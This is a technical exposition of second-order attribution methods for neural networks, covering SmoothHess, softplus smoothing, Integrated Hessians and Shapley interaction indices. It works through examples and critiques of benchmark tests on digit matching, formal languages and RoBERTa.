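Holding the attention weights constant also makes the scores miss any effect a word has through those weights, as when "not" matters mainly because it increases the attention weight on "bad". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* tested how much this matters for single words by comparing LRP scores with the change in BERT's prediction after deleting each word. On two sets of film reviews, scores computed with constant attention weights matched the effects of deletion better than those from a version of LRP that also passes scores back through the weights. The advantage came from the middle and later layers, though in the earlier layers passing scores through the weights sometimes worked better.

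## Averaging the Hessian over a region: smoothing and path integration

The Hessian at a single input does not capture curvature elsewhere, so the usual remedy is to average it over a region. The mixed difference equals the uniform average of the corresponding Hessian entry over the whole rectangle, multiplied by the rectangle's area. Smoothing methods average over points around the actual input, while Integrated Hessians averages along the straight line from the reference input to the actual input. A ReLU network has curvature only at its kinks, so the score depends on which kinks the region contains and how much weight each receives.

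### Softplus: smoothing every neuron

The simplest way to smooth a ReLU network is to replace each max(0, z) with the softplus function:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β gives a sharper bend. Janizek and colleagues make this replacement after training, without changing the network's weights. They print the exponent as −βz, which would give a smooth version of max(0, −z) instead. Torop and colleagues print the correct exponent, βz.

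The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is a bump around z = 0 with height β/4 and area 1. Replacing ReLU with softplus spreads the sudden change of slope over a range a few times 1/β wide.

The capped sum is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and at (1, 1) the ReLU's input is −1. Replacing the ReLU with softplus gives H_12 = −0.197 there with β = 1, and −0.00045 with β = 10. With β = 10, softplus's curvature is concentrated so close to the ReLU's kink that the score at (1, 1) almost misses the interaction. With β = 1, the score has the right sign, but the smoothing changes the model. The output at (1, 1) drops from 1 to 0.69, and the mixed difference shrinks from −1 to −0.24. No β gives a score stronger than −0.224 at this input.

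The score also depends on how the network is built. Writing the capped sum as 1 − 0.1·ReLU(10·(1 − x1 − x2)) leaves the function unchanged, but with β = 1, softplus now gives −0.00045 instead of −0.197, because multiplying z by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10. A single β therefore smooths different neurons by different amounts. Janizek and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Their method meets this requirement for smooth networks, but the softplus step can violate it for ReLU networks.

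### SmoothHess: smoothing the output

Torop and colleagues avoid this problem by blurring the network's output. Their blurred function h(x) is the average of f(x + δ), where δ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each feature. The noise can also have a different width in different directions. The blur rounds off the kinks, so h has a Hessian everywhere, and that Hessian is the SmoothHess score. Because h depends only on the outputs of f, two networks that compute the same function always get the same score.

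The difficulty is to compute it, since the network's own Hessian is zero at every sampled point. Torop and colleagues use a form of Stein's lemma, which replaces a derivative with a product involving the noise:

H_ij of h at x = average of δ_i · g_j(x + δ) / σ²

For smooth functions, this follows from integration by parts. An earlier version of the identity required slopes that change continuously, which rules out ReLU networks. Torop and colleagues prove that the right-hand side still gives the Hessian of h when the slopes jump.

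The right-hand side of the formula is the slope of the best-fitting straight line in a plot of the derivative along x_j against the noise in x_i. A jump in the derivative tilts this line even if no sampled point lies exactly on the kink.

The algorithm needs only ordinary gradients:

1. Draw n noise vectors δ.
2. Compute the gradient at each x + δ with one backward pass.
3. Multiply every entry of δ by every entry of its gradient and divide by σ², which gives one matrix per draw.
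4. Average the n matrices.
5. Average the result with its own transpose, because entries (i, j) and (j, i) can differ when n is finite.

For the capped sum at (1, 1), the slope along x1 is 1 if the noise moves the input below the line x1 + x2 = 1, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1, 24% of draws cross the line, and the noise in x2 averages −0.92 in those draws. The score is 0.24 · (−0.92), or about −0.220. With σ = 0.25, the score is −0.021, and only about 1 draw in 430 crosses the line, so an estimate from 100 draws would be exactly zero about four times out of five.

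How many draws are enough? Torop and colleagues prove that the error exceeds ε with probability at most γ if

n ≥ (4/ε²) · (C·√d + √(log(4/γ)/c))²

where d is the number of features, and C and c are constants that depend on the network and the noise. (The full bound takes the larger of two such expressions with different constants.) The error here is the most that the error matrix can stretch a vector of length 1, which is at least as large as the error in any single entry. So the number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, and halving the error takes four times as many. The bound can't tell a user what n to choose, because C and c are unknown for a real network. Narrow noise makes matters worse, since step 3 divides by σ² and the individual matrices become larger and more variable.

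The plain average of the gradients from step 2 is SmoothGrad, a common score for single features, and it equals the gradient of the same blurred function h. Together with the averaged Hessian, it gives a second-order approximation of the network near the input. The matrices in step 3 are the main obstacle for large inputs because the time and memory they require grow with d².

### Tests of SmoothHess

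In their first test, Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network to memorise K·x1·x2, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant of the plane. At the origin, a symmetric average of the second derivative is 2.5, the mean of the four values. SmoothHess gave about 2.5 for all noise variances above roughly 0.003. At lower variances, it reflected small irregularities in the network. The softplus Hessian rarely gave 2.5 for β between 0.1 and 10,000. Torop and colleagues attribute this to softplus smoothing each internal neuron separately, which doesn't treat all directions around the input alike.

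The symmetric average, 2.5, may not be the relevant value. It describes small random changes in every direction, but most questions about absent features concern only one direction. For example, moving both features from 0 to 1 stays inside the first quadrant, where the mixed difference is 5.

The second test used image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FMNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR10). Torop and colleagues computed a gradient and a Hessian at each test image, used them to predict the network's output at random points nearby, and measured the mean squared error. For the logit of the predicted class, within a distance of 1 from the image, the errors were:

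| Approximation | MNIST | FMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 0.000067 | 0.000043 | 0.12 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 0.000081 | 0.000065 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad only | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.49 |
| Softplus gradient only | 0.00039 | 0.00026 | 0.52 |
| Plain gradient | 0.067 | 0.060 | 5.0 |

SmoothHess had the smallest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, distance and output (a logit or a hidden neuron). Its σ was chosen from only three candidates, while softplus used the best of more than 100 values of β. The candidates for σ were based on the fact that, in d dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ per feature has a length close to σ√d. Covering a distance of 1 therefore requires σ = 1/√d, which is about 0.036 for a digit image with 784 pixels.

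Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad reduced the error by a factor of about four to six, so the smoothed second derivatives contain information about the network that the gradients don't. But a good fit to the output doesn't confirm the score of any particular pair of features, since a few large Hessian entries could account for most of the improvement.

Torop and colleagues also used these approximations to attack the classifiers, by searching for a small change to the image that would lower the probability of the predicted class. On CIFAR10, with changes of length 0.4, the attack based on SmoothHess and SmoothGrad left 15.0% of predictions unchanged, compared with 17.0% for SmoothGrad alone and 23.5% for the softplus gradient and Hessian. At length 1, SmoothGrad alone changed every prediction, while adding SmoothHess left 4.5% unchanged. Torop and colleagues suspect the network is too complicated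 over such a large area for second-order terms to help.

In their last example, a network estimated how much air a patient can exhale in one second, using recordings that clinics normally discard because the patient coughed. For a patient who coughed early, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the flat stretches that the coughing had left in the curve. In a network with narrower filters, the interactions were between moments close together in time. That fits the design, because narrow filters combine distant moments only in the last layers, but two recordings are too few to test this explanation.

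### The width of the smoothing

For the capped sum at (1, 1), the SmoothHess score changes with the noise as follows:

| σ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.000 | −0.021 | −0.208 | −0.242 | −0.220 | −0.133 | −0.069 |

The score stays far from the mixed difference of −1 at every noise level. With little noise, the sampled points don't reach the kink, and with a lot of noise, they spread so widely that only a small fraction of them lie near it.

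A wider blur removes more of a small ripple's effect on the Hessian. Adding the earlier ripple, 0.01·sin(100·x1)·sin(100·x2), to x1·x2 raises H_12 at the origin from 1 to 101. Blurring with σ = 0.01 reduces it to 37.8, and σ = 0.03 reduces it to 1.01. The contribution from x1·x2 stays at 1 because its mixed second derivative is constant.

Each of these numbers is correct, but they describe how the two features interact over changes of different sizes, so a score is incomplete without its σ. The right width depends on the question. The ripple is relevant when studying tiny perturbations, but usually not when explaining a prediction.

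Shahid and colleagues train a second network to predict the first network's slopes, which also smooths them. If the second network can't reproduce every jump in the slopes, it fits a gradual curve whose derivative is no longer zero. But the width of this smoothing depends on the architecture and training, so nobody chooses it or can report it. They used three hidden layers for one dataset and five for the other, which may well have smoothed the two by different amounts.

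The Hessian that Shahid and colleagues estimate need not be symmetric either. The second network predicts the slopes along x1 and x2 through separate outputs, so the slope along x1 may change with x2 at a different rate than the slope along x2 changes with x1. They leave symmetry to future work. SmoothHess estimates from a finite sample can also be asymmetric, but the asymmetry shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

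### Integrated Hessians: averaging along a path

Integrated Hessians starts from the score that Integrated Gradients gives to feature i:

φ_i(x) = (x_i − r_i) · ∫ g_i(r + u(x − r)) du, with u running from 0 to 1

This score is itself a function of the input. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time, to find how much feature j contributes to the score of feature i. For two different features, the derivation takes three steps:

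1. Differentiate φ_i along x_j. When x moves, the point at position u on the line moves only u times as far, so the derivative contains a factor u: (x_i − r_i) · ∫ u · H_ij(r + u(x − r)) du.
2. Evaluate this derivative at each point r + v(x − r) between the reference and the input. The distance x_i − r_i becomes v(x_i − r_i), and the position u becomes uv.
3. Integrate over v from 0 to 1 and multiply by x_j − r_j.

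The result is

Γ_ij = (x_i − r_i)(x_j − r_j) · ∫ ∫ uv · H_ij(r + uv(x − r)) du dv

Janizek and colleagues write α and β for u and v, so their formula has the factor αβ. This β is unrelated to the β in softplus. A feature's own term, Γ_ii, also contains an average of the slope g_i, because x_i appears both in front of the integral in φ_i and inside it.

The position on the line depends only on the product t = uv. Combining all pairs (u, v) with the same product gives a single integral in which H_ij at position t has weight t·log(1/t). This weight is zero at both ends of the line, peaks at t ≈ 0.37 and integrates to 1/4. Integrated Hessians therefore gives no weight to the Hessian at the input, which is the only Hessian that curvature and Hessian × Input use.

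The sum property holds because Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the function they explain. Here that function is φ_i, which is zero at the reference input, so the entries Γ_i1, Γ_i2, ... add up to φ_i(x). Adding φ_i(x) over all features gives f(x) − f(r). For a smooth model Γ_ij equals Γ_ji, so each pair of features contributes 2Γ_ij to the sum.

Integrating along a path can recover an interaction that the Hessian misses at the data points, as exclusive-or shows. The network that Janizek and colleagues trained on it is saturated at all four data points, but its output bends along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). With both features on, Integrated Hessians gives each feature an own term of 5.48 and each ordered pair −5.48. The four entries sum to zero, as they should, because the output is the same as at the reference. The negative entries show that the two features cancel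 each other.

This kind of saturation also occurs in language. A sentiment network was 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" is negative, and 99.84% confident when the phrase had four negative adjectives instead of one. Integrated Hessians gave positive interactions between the adjectives, as the mixed difference does for "bad" and "awful".

In another application, Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the responses of leukemia cells for 12,362 combinations of a patient sample and a pair of drugs. Using Integrated Hessians, they found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, and data from outside the training set supported it.

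### The path and softplus together

In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero at almost every point of the line, so Integrated Hessians needs the softplus replacement too. But it can use a much sharper bend, because the path passes through the bend and the bend doesn't have to be wide enough to reach the input. For the capped sum at (1, 1) with β = 10, the Hessian at the input is −0.00045, while Integrated Hessians gives each ordered pair −0.169. As β grows, the latter approaches −0.173, the exact value for the kink.

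A sharp bend requires more points on the line, because widely spaced points can miss it. For a network with a single softplus neuron, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most in proportion to dβ², so doubling β can require four times as many points. In randomly initialised networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers, the sum of the scores also approached the change in output faster when β was smaller. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and never needed more than 300.

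With 500 features, 50 Hessians take the equivalent of about 300,000 evaluations of the model, more than twice as many as the mixed differences for all pairs. By this count, Integrated Hessians needs fewer evaluations only above roughly 1,200 features. In practice the gap can be smaller or reversed because, as Janizek and colleagues note, graphics processors can compute the Hessian in parallel.

### Two worked examples

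For x1·x2, H_12 is 1 everywhere, so with a zero reference each ordered pair gets a quarter of the product. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the product, which leaves a quarter for each feature's own term. The capped sum has a single kink on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), at t = 0.5. The weight there is 0.5·log 2, or 0.347, and it is halved because x1 + x2 grows twice as fast as t. Each ordered pair therefore gets −0.173.

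| | Product at (2, 3) | Capped sum at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x1 alone | 0 | 1 |
| Own term of x1 | 1.5 | 0.673 |
| Mixed difference | 6 | −1 |
| Each ordered pair | 1.5 | −0.173 |
| Both orders together | 3 | −0.347 |

Janizek and colleagues interpret the own term as a feature's main effect, after subtracting its interactions with all other features. The product doesn't fit this interpretation, because half of the output goes to the own terms even though neither feature changes the output without the other. For the capped sum, integrating along the path recovers only about a third of the interaction, which Hessian × Input misses completely.

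We can't correct this with a constant factor. At the input (c, c), with c at least 1, the capped sum still has a mixed difference of −1, but each ordered pair gets −¼·log(2c). That is −0.448 at (3, 3) and −1.325 at (100, 100). The interaction appears stronger the further the input lies beyond the ceiling, even though the model's outputs at the four corners stay the same. The own terms grow by the same amount, so the total stays at 1 and checking the sum property doesn't reveal the problem.

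The path can also miss an interaction entirely. For example, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5) responds to the first feature only if the second is absent. At (1, 1) with a zero reference, the output is 0.5 with x1 alone and 0 in the other three cases, so the mixed difference is −0.5. But every Integrated Hessians score is zero, because the function is flat along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which does not cross the kink elsewhere in the rectangle.

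For gradual saturation, the results are much better. Here are the scores for 1 − e^−(x1 + x2), again with a zero reference:

| Input | Mixed difference | Hessian × Input | Integrated Hessians, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | −0.009 | −0.008 | −0.005 |
| (1, 1) | −0.400 | −0.135 | −0.227 |
| (3, 3) | −0.903 | −0.022 | −0.686 |

Unlike Curvature and Hessian × Input, Integrated Hessians puts the three inputs in the right order. Its scores are too small, by about half at first and by a quarter at (3, 3), so it is more useful for ranking interactions than for measuring them.

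### Homogeneous models

For some models, the path adds nothing. If f is homogeneous of degree k, its Hessian at position t on the line from zero is t^(k − 2) times the Hessian at the input. Integrating this with the weight t·log(1/t) gives 1/k², so

Γ_ij = x_i x_j H_ij / k²

For a homogeneous function and a zero reference, Integrated Hessians equals Hessian × Input divided by a constant, so both methods rank the pairs in the same order. The length function sqrt(x1² + x2²) is homogeneous of degree 1, so at (3, 4) each ordered pair gets −1.152, the same as its Hessian × Input score.

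The similarity models of Eberle and colleagues have degree 2, so Integrated Hessians gives each pair exactly a quarter of its Hessian × Product score. Counting both orders, the pairs add up to half the similarity, and the own terms make up the other half. For these models, Hessian × Product is the better choice if the pair scores should account for the whole similarity. It also avoids computing a Hessian at dozens of points, but it is just as vulnerable to noisy gradients.

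### The Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index, both from game theory, average a pair's mixed difference itself over every combination of present and absent other features. The Shapley interaction index gives each possible number of present features the same total weight. The Shapley-Taylor index uses different weights and adds scores for single features, so that all the scores sum to f(x) − f(r). It also never assigns the joint effect of a pair to one of its members. With more than a few dozen features, there are too many combinations to evaluate, so both indices have to be estimated by sampling.

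The Shapley-Taylor index for pairs can differ from Integrated Hessians even when computed exactly, although Sarpong and Commey describe it as an approximation of Integrated Hessians that samples sets of present features. For x1·x2 at (2, 3), there are no other features, so there is only one context and nothing to sample. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair 6 and each single feature 0, while Integrated Hessians gives the pair 3 and each feature's own term 1.5.

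The claim probably comes from the single-feature case, where the analogy works better. Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both split x1·x2 evenly between the two features. For pairs, both methods' scores still sum to the change in output, but the methods distribute it differently.

Sarpong and Commey also cite the first theorem of Janizek and colleagues as proof that Integrated Hessians is the only method with certain properties. That theorem is about how many points are needed on the line and does not prove this.

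### The reference input again

Like the mixed difference, Integrated Hessians depends on the reference input. For x1·x2, it assigns (x1 − r1)(x2 − r2)/4 to each ordered pair. At the input (1, 1), a reference of (0, 0) gives each ordered pair 0.25. With a reference of (1, 0), the first feature equals its reference value, so each pair gets 0 and the whole output of 1 goes to the second feature's own term.

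When no single reference input is an obvious choice, Janizek and colleagues average the scores over many reference inputs, which they call Expected Hessians. They compared four choices of reference on simulated data whose target was a sum of products of features: every feature at its minimum, one random point within the features' ranges, an average over many such points, and an average over the training data. Both averages identified the interactions better than either single reference, and averaging over the training data worked best.

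The formula for x1·x2 suggests why the minimum did badly as a baseline. If both features average 0 and have a minimum of −3, an input with both features at 0 gets a score of 9/4 = 2.25 for each ordered pair. An input with both features at −2, which is far from typical, gets only 0.25.

When features are correlated, averaging over training data makes a pair's score partly reflect that correlation rather than interaction in the model. Suppose both features have mean 0 and their covariance is 0.8. Averaging (x1 − r1)(x2 − r2)/4 over training points r gives x1·x2/4 + 0.2. The covariance adds 0.2 to the score for every input, including (0, 0), even though the model hasn't changed.

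## Tests on networks whose interactions are known

To test an interaction score, we need a correct answer to compare it with, which nobody has for an ordinary network. Eberle and colleagues, Jumelet and Zuidema, and Janizek and colleagues therefore each write down a rule, generate data from it, train a network until it makes almost no mistakes, and assume that the network combines the features as the rule does. Jumelet and Zuidema call such a network a grey box, because the data give good reason to believe that it relies on certain features, but its inner workings are unknown.

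The assumption can fail because two functions can agree on every training example and still have different derivatives, or compute the same outputs in different ways.

### Matching digits

Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matches between two random sequences of six digits. The correct explanation is a 6-by-6 table that marks the matching pairs. They represented each digit by a list of ten non-negative numbers, and made the lists for different digits correlated so that the task wouldn't be too simple. Each sequence supplies 60 inputs, which pass through two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a top layer of 50. The network's output is the dot product of the two sequences' top-layer activations. After 10,000 training steps, the mean squared error was 0.001, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.03 matches.

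Each scoring rule produces 60 · 60 = 3,600 numbers. Eberle and colleagues added up the 100 numbers for each pair of digits and compared the resulting 36 scores with the correct table using cosine similarity. Averaged over many examples, the similarity was low for Saliency and Curvature, much higher for Hessian × Product, and highest for BiLRP with γ = 0.09.

If 4 of the 36 pairs match, a rule that gives every pair the same score has a similarity of √(4/36), or 0.33, so a low similarity here can be well above zero.

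A simplified version of the task shows why Curvature does no better than Saliency. Suppose that each digit's list has a 1 in the digit's own place and 0 everywhere else, and that the network compares two digits by taking the dot product of their lists. The Hessian for those two digits is then a 10-by-10 table with ones on the diagonal. Adding up the scores for the pair gives:

| | Two 7s | A 7 and a 2 |
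|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature | 10 | 10 |
| Hessian × Product | 1 | 0 |

Saliency is the same for both pairs because every position always contains a digit. Curvature is the same because the network can match any digit equally well at these positions. Multiplying the Hessian by the inputs selects the entry for the two digits present, which is 1 only if they match.

The task also suits Hessian × Product unusually well. If no digit's list is a weighted sum of the others, the number of matches is exactly a sum of terms, each a constant times one input from each sequence. Hessian × Product is exact for such a function, so it would have perfectly explained a network that had learned the function in this form.

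On the trained network, however, Hessian × Product gave some pairs spurious negative scores. Eberle and colleagues argue that the network and the counting function are exact copies, so their explanations should be the same. But training only fixed the network's output for lists that represent digits. Its slopes depend on its output for slightly different lists, which represent no digit and never appeared in training. The negative scores may therefore accurately reflect the network's slopes, even though they don't help explain how it counts matches.

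BiLRP also had an advantage over the three simple rules because its γ could be adjusted to the task, and a nonzero γ suppresses negative scores, which are always wrong here.

### Formal languages

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. Jumelet and Zuidema generated strings that follow the rules, corrupted them by changing as little as possible, and trained networks to distinguish the valid strings from the corrupted ones. They report results for LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep a memory of what they have read, and say that transformers gave similar results. Each LSTM had one layer of 20 hidden units and reached 100% accuracy on both the training strings and the 20% held out.

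They used three languages:

- Identity rule: the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random. There are three symbols, and the only correct pair is the first two positions.
- Nested brackets: the strings contain round and square brackets that close in the right order, as in ([])(). Each bracket's correct partner is the one that opens or closes it.
- Palindromes: the second half mirrors the first, but with its own set of symbols, as in abBA. Each symbol's correct partner is its mirror image.

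They measure the average relative rank. For each symbol that has a correct partner, they rank its interactions from 0 (lowest) to N − 1 (highest), where N is the length of the string. They divide the partner's rank by N − 1 and average the results. In a string of 11 symbols, a partner with the second-highest score has a relative rank of 9/10. A perfect method averages 1, and random scores average about 0.5.

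Some of their results are:

| Method | Reference input | Identity rule | Nested brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | none | 0.93 | 0.413 | 0.523 |
| Hessian × Input | none stated | 0.66 | 0.542 | 0.523 |
| Integrated Hessians | zeros | 0.81 | 0.591 | 0.505 |
| Integrated Hessians | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.723 | 0.693 |
| Integrated Hessians | corrupted strings | 0.31 | 0.665 | 0.535 |
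| Shapley interaction index | zeros | 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.472 |
| Shapley interaction index | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Shapley interaction index | corrupted strings | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | zeros | 0.83 | 0.583 | 0.472 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | well-formed strings | 1.00 | 0.876 | 0.999 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | corrupted strings | 1.00 | 0.820 | 0.917 |

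The tables in the study give no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences, such as 0.505 against 0.523, mean little.

### Why Curvature finds one rule and misses the others

On the identity rule, Curvature beats every method that uses zeros as the reference input. But this language is an easy test, because only two symbols affect the answer. Any score that measures whether both features matter, such as the product of gradients, would also rank this pair near the top.

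The other two languages don't have this weakness. Changing any single bracket, or any single letter of a palindrome, makes the string ill-formed, so every symbol matters. If a score measures only how much each symbol matters, it ranks the possible partners of every symbol in the same order. Each symbol is the partner of exactly one other, so the true partners fill every place in that order once, and the average is 0.5. A score can beat 0.5 only by showing which symbols are partners. On these two languages, Curvature and Hessian × Input stay close to 0.5.

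Nested brackets are also difficult because all the brackets interact with each other. Suppose the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and the reference input replaces each bracket with the same bracket of the other type, so that ( becomes [. In a well-formed string, replacing one bracket of a matching pair and leaving the rest unchanged makes the string ill-formed, but replacing both makes it well-formed again. The mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. For two brackets that aren't partners, replacing both breaks two pairs, and the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A method therefore has to tell a strong interaction from a weaker one, rather than an interaction from none.

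This still doesn't explain why Curvature fell below chance, to 0.413. If saturation had only wiped out the signal, the result would be about 0.5. Two effects may partly cancel. Suppose the network's output levels off when it is sure of its answer, adding −3 to the second derivative for every pair of brackets. If matching adds +2 for partners, their second derivative is −1 and their Curvature, which is its square, is 1, while all other pairs have a Curvature of 9. Partners would then rank last even though the network treats them differently from other pairs. Nobody has tested this explanation, but comparing the unsquared second derivatives of partners and other pairs would be a simple test.

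### Signs and ranks

Multiplying the Hessian by the input lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.66 on the identity rule and raises it from 0.413 to 0.542 on nested brackets. The reason may be how the study combined the Hessian entries for each pair of symbols into one number. The network receives each symbol as a list of numbers, one for each symbol in the language, so a pair of brackets has 4 · 4 = 16 Hessian entries. Jumelet and Zuidema don't state how they combined these entries, or whether they squared Hessian × Input as they squared the Hessian.

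If the scores were ranked with their signs, a strongly negative interaction would come last, behind unrelated pairs with scores near zero. In the identity-rule language, only the first two symbols are related, so the correct pair comes first if its score is positive and last if it is negative. An average of 0.66 is about what we would see if the scoring rule found the right pair every time but gave it a negative score in a third of the strings. Curvature can't be negative, so it doesn't have this problem.

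Integrated Hessians shows the same pattern more clearly. With corrupted strings as the reference, its average is 0.31, well below chance. The language has only one relevant pair, so the method most likely gave that pair negative scores in most strings. It might have succeeded if the scores had been ranked by absolute value.

The study also leaves the direction of the ranking unclear for Group Ablation, which scores a pair by the output for the whole string minus the output with both symbols replaced. The score is 0 for a matching pair of brackets, because replacing both with the other type keeps the string well-formed, and 1 for any other pair, because the string becomes ill-formed. The correct pair should therefore come last, but the study reports a perfect 1.000 for this method, so the code presumably reverses the sign.

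For nested brackets, the multiplication probably helps for the same reason as in digit matching, by leaving out the Hessian entries for brackets that aren't in the string. Even so, 0.542 is hardly better than chance.

### The reference input matters more than the approximation

The Shapley interaction index averages exact mixed differences, so the fairest comparison for Hessian × Input is this index with a reference of zeros. Their results are close for all three languages: 0.66 and 0.70 for the identity rule, 0.542 and 0.555 for nested brackets, and 0.523 and 0.472 for palindromes. These averages show that, with zero as the reference, replacing the approximation with an exact calculation would have improved the results little, though the two methods may still disagree on individual strings.

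A list of zeros represents no symbol, and the network never saw such a list in training. The exact indices do far better with reference strings made of real symbols. When Jumelet and Zuidema replaced each bracket with the same bracket of the other type, the Shapley interaction index reached 1.000 and the Shapley-Taylor index reached 0.999.

Integrated Hessians reached only 0.837 with this reference. Its straight-line path between the two strings passes through symbols that are part round bracket and part square bracket, which the network also never saw, while the Shapley indices evaluate only strings of real brackets. Derivatives have a similar drawback for any symbolic input, because they describe the effect of changing a symbol slightly, and no slightly changed symbols exist.

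Swapping bracket types works so well because it uses knowledge of the language. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that this has no clear equivalent for ordinary sentences. A more general approach draws the replacement symbols from strings in the data that share the remaining symbols. For nested brackets, this gave 0.989 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.991 for the Shapley-Taylor index.

### Did the network learn to match brackets?

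In Jumelet and Zuidema's test on nested brackets, a network could classify every string correctly by counting, without knowing which bracket closes which. A well-formed string has as many ( as ) and as many [ as ]. They corrupted each string by changing a single bracket into another one, which always upsets at least one of these balances. Their argument that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by relying on the grammar therefore doesn't hold for this test.

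The results of the exact indices make it unlikely that the network only counts brackets. If we replace the first and fourth brackets of ()() with square ones, we get [)(], which is ill-formed but still has as many closing as opening brackets of each type. In a network that only counts, the first bracket would interact as strongly with the fourth as with the second, its partner. Partners would then often tie with other brackets, and the average relative rank could hardly reach 1.000. The network must have learned to match brackets in the right order, so Curvature did miss something that the network does.

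### A language model without a known answer

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried the methods on RoBERTa, which they used to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. No exact rule defines the interactions here, so they used a grammatical analysis. A parser linked each word to the word it depends on (in "the sugar", "the" depends on "sugar"), and they computed the average relative rank of these links.

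The Shapley interaction index reached 0.746 with zeros as the reference and 0.668 with the model's padding symbol. The Shapley-Taylor index reached 0.741 and 0.708, and Integrated Hessians 0.577 and 0.516. Zeros had been a poor choice for the formal languages but gave some of the best results here. Success on a small artificial task may therefore not carry over to a large model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem.

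We can't read these numbers as measures of faithfulness, because the network may combine words in ways that a parser doesn't. The ranks correlated only weakly (0.14) with the model's judgement of the sentence. They also fell as sentences got longer, since each word then had more candidates that could outrank the right one.

The study has no results for the simple second-derivative rules on RoBERTa because the full Hessian took too much computation. Calculating Curvature exactly does require the full Hessian, because it squares every entry. But Hessian × Input for whole words takes much less computation if we add up the scores without squaring them. A single Hessian-vector product multiplies the Hessian by a vector containing one word's input values and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the result elementwise by the input and summing within each word gives that word's scores with all the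 others. A 14-word sentence then takes 14 such products instead of 10,752, so this test could still be run.

### Removing an interaction and retraining

Janizek and colleagues adapted a test for single features called remove and retrain. The original version removes the features that a method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much its performance drops. A better ranking should make performance drop faster.

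Removing an interaction is harder than removing a feature. Janizek and colleagues give the example x1 + x2 + 0.1·x3·x4 with every feature equal to 1. The only interaction is between x3 and x4, but removing x1 and x2 changes the output much more because their separate effects are larger. They therefore left the features unchanged and removed the interaction from the target the network learns to predict.

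Their data had ten independent, normally distributed features. The target was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each a function of a different pair of features, with random weights summing to 1. In each dataset, all the terms had the same form: x_i·x_j, tanh(x_i + x_j), cos(x_i + x_j), max(x_i, x_j) or min(x_i, x_j). They removed a term by multiplying it by random noise, so that removing the largest terms first would make the error grow fastest. They trained five new networks after each removal.

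For all five forms, the error grew faster with Integrated Hessians than with the plain, unsquared Hessian at the input. The Shapley interaction index did as well as Integrated Hessians. In the journal version of the paper, Janizek and colleagues also tested the Shapley-Taylor index, which did equally well, and the Archipelago detector, which did worse.

The comparison with the plain Hessian may not have been fair. The networks had three layers of 64 ReLU neurons, and Janizek and colleagues don't say whether they replaced the ReLUs with softplus for the plain Hessian, as they do for Integrated Hessians. If they didn't, the Hessian was zero and its ranking of the pairs was arbitrary.

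Four of the five forms also contain more than an interaction. For example:

max(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2)/2 + |x1 − x2|/2

The first part is additive, and only the second is an interaction. The test removes both parts when it removes this term, so it measures how well a method finds the pairs with the largest terms, which needn't be the pairs with the strongest interactions. Here the two rankings largely agree, because all the terms in a dataset have the same form and differ mainly in their weights.

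### Rank correlations

The preprint by Janizek and colleagues contains a more direct test, which the main text of the journal version no longer mentions. They used five independent, normally distributed features and two targets. The first was a sum of products for all ten pairs:

y = 10·x1·x2 − 9·x1·x3 + 8·x1·x4 − ... − x4·x5

The second had the same kind of weights but used the maximum or minimum of each pair instead of the product. The networks had two hidden layers of smooth tanh neurons and explained over 99% of the variation in the target.

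For each input, Janizek and colleagues compared a method's ranking of the ten pairs with the ranking of the true terms. They also averaged the size of each pair's score over all inputs, ignoring the sign, and compared those rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| | Products, all inputs | Products, one input | Max and min, all inputs | Max and min, one input |
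|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |

The Hessian's fall from 1.000 to 0.008 on the products follows from the formula. The second derivative for x1 and x2 is 10 at every input, so averaging its absolute value over the data gives the correct weight. But at a single input the true term is 10·x1·x2, whose sign depends on the features. If x1 is 2 and x2 is −1, the term is −20, which may well be the lowest of the ten, while the Hessian entry is still 10, the highest. The features are positive as often as negative, so the agreements and disagreements between the two rankings average out to zero.

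The table labels this row the Hessian, but the accompanying text describes the inputs multiplied by the Hessian. Only the plain Hessian fits the number. Hessian × Input would multiply each weight by the two feature values, giving exactly 10·x1·x2, −9·x1·x3 and so on, so its rank correlation would be 1 for a network that had learned the target perfectly. The result is therefore evidence against using the Hessian without the inputs, but not against Hessian × Input.

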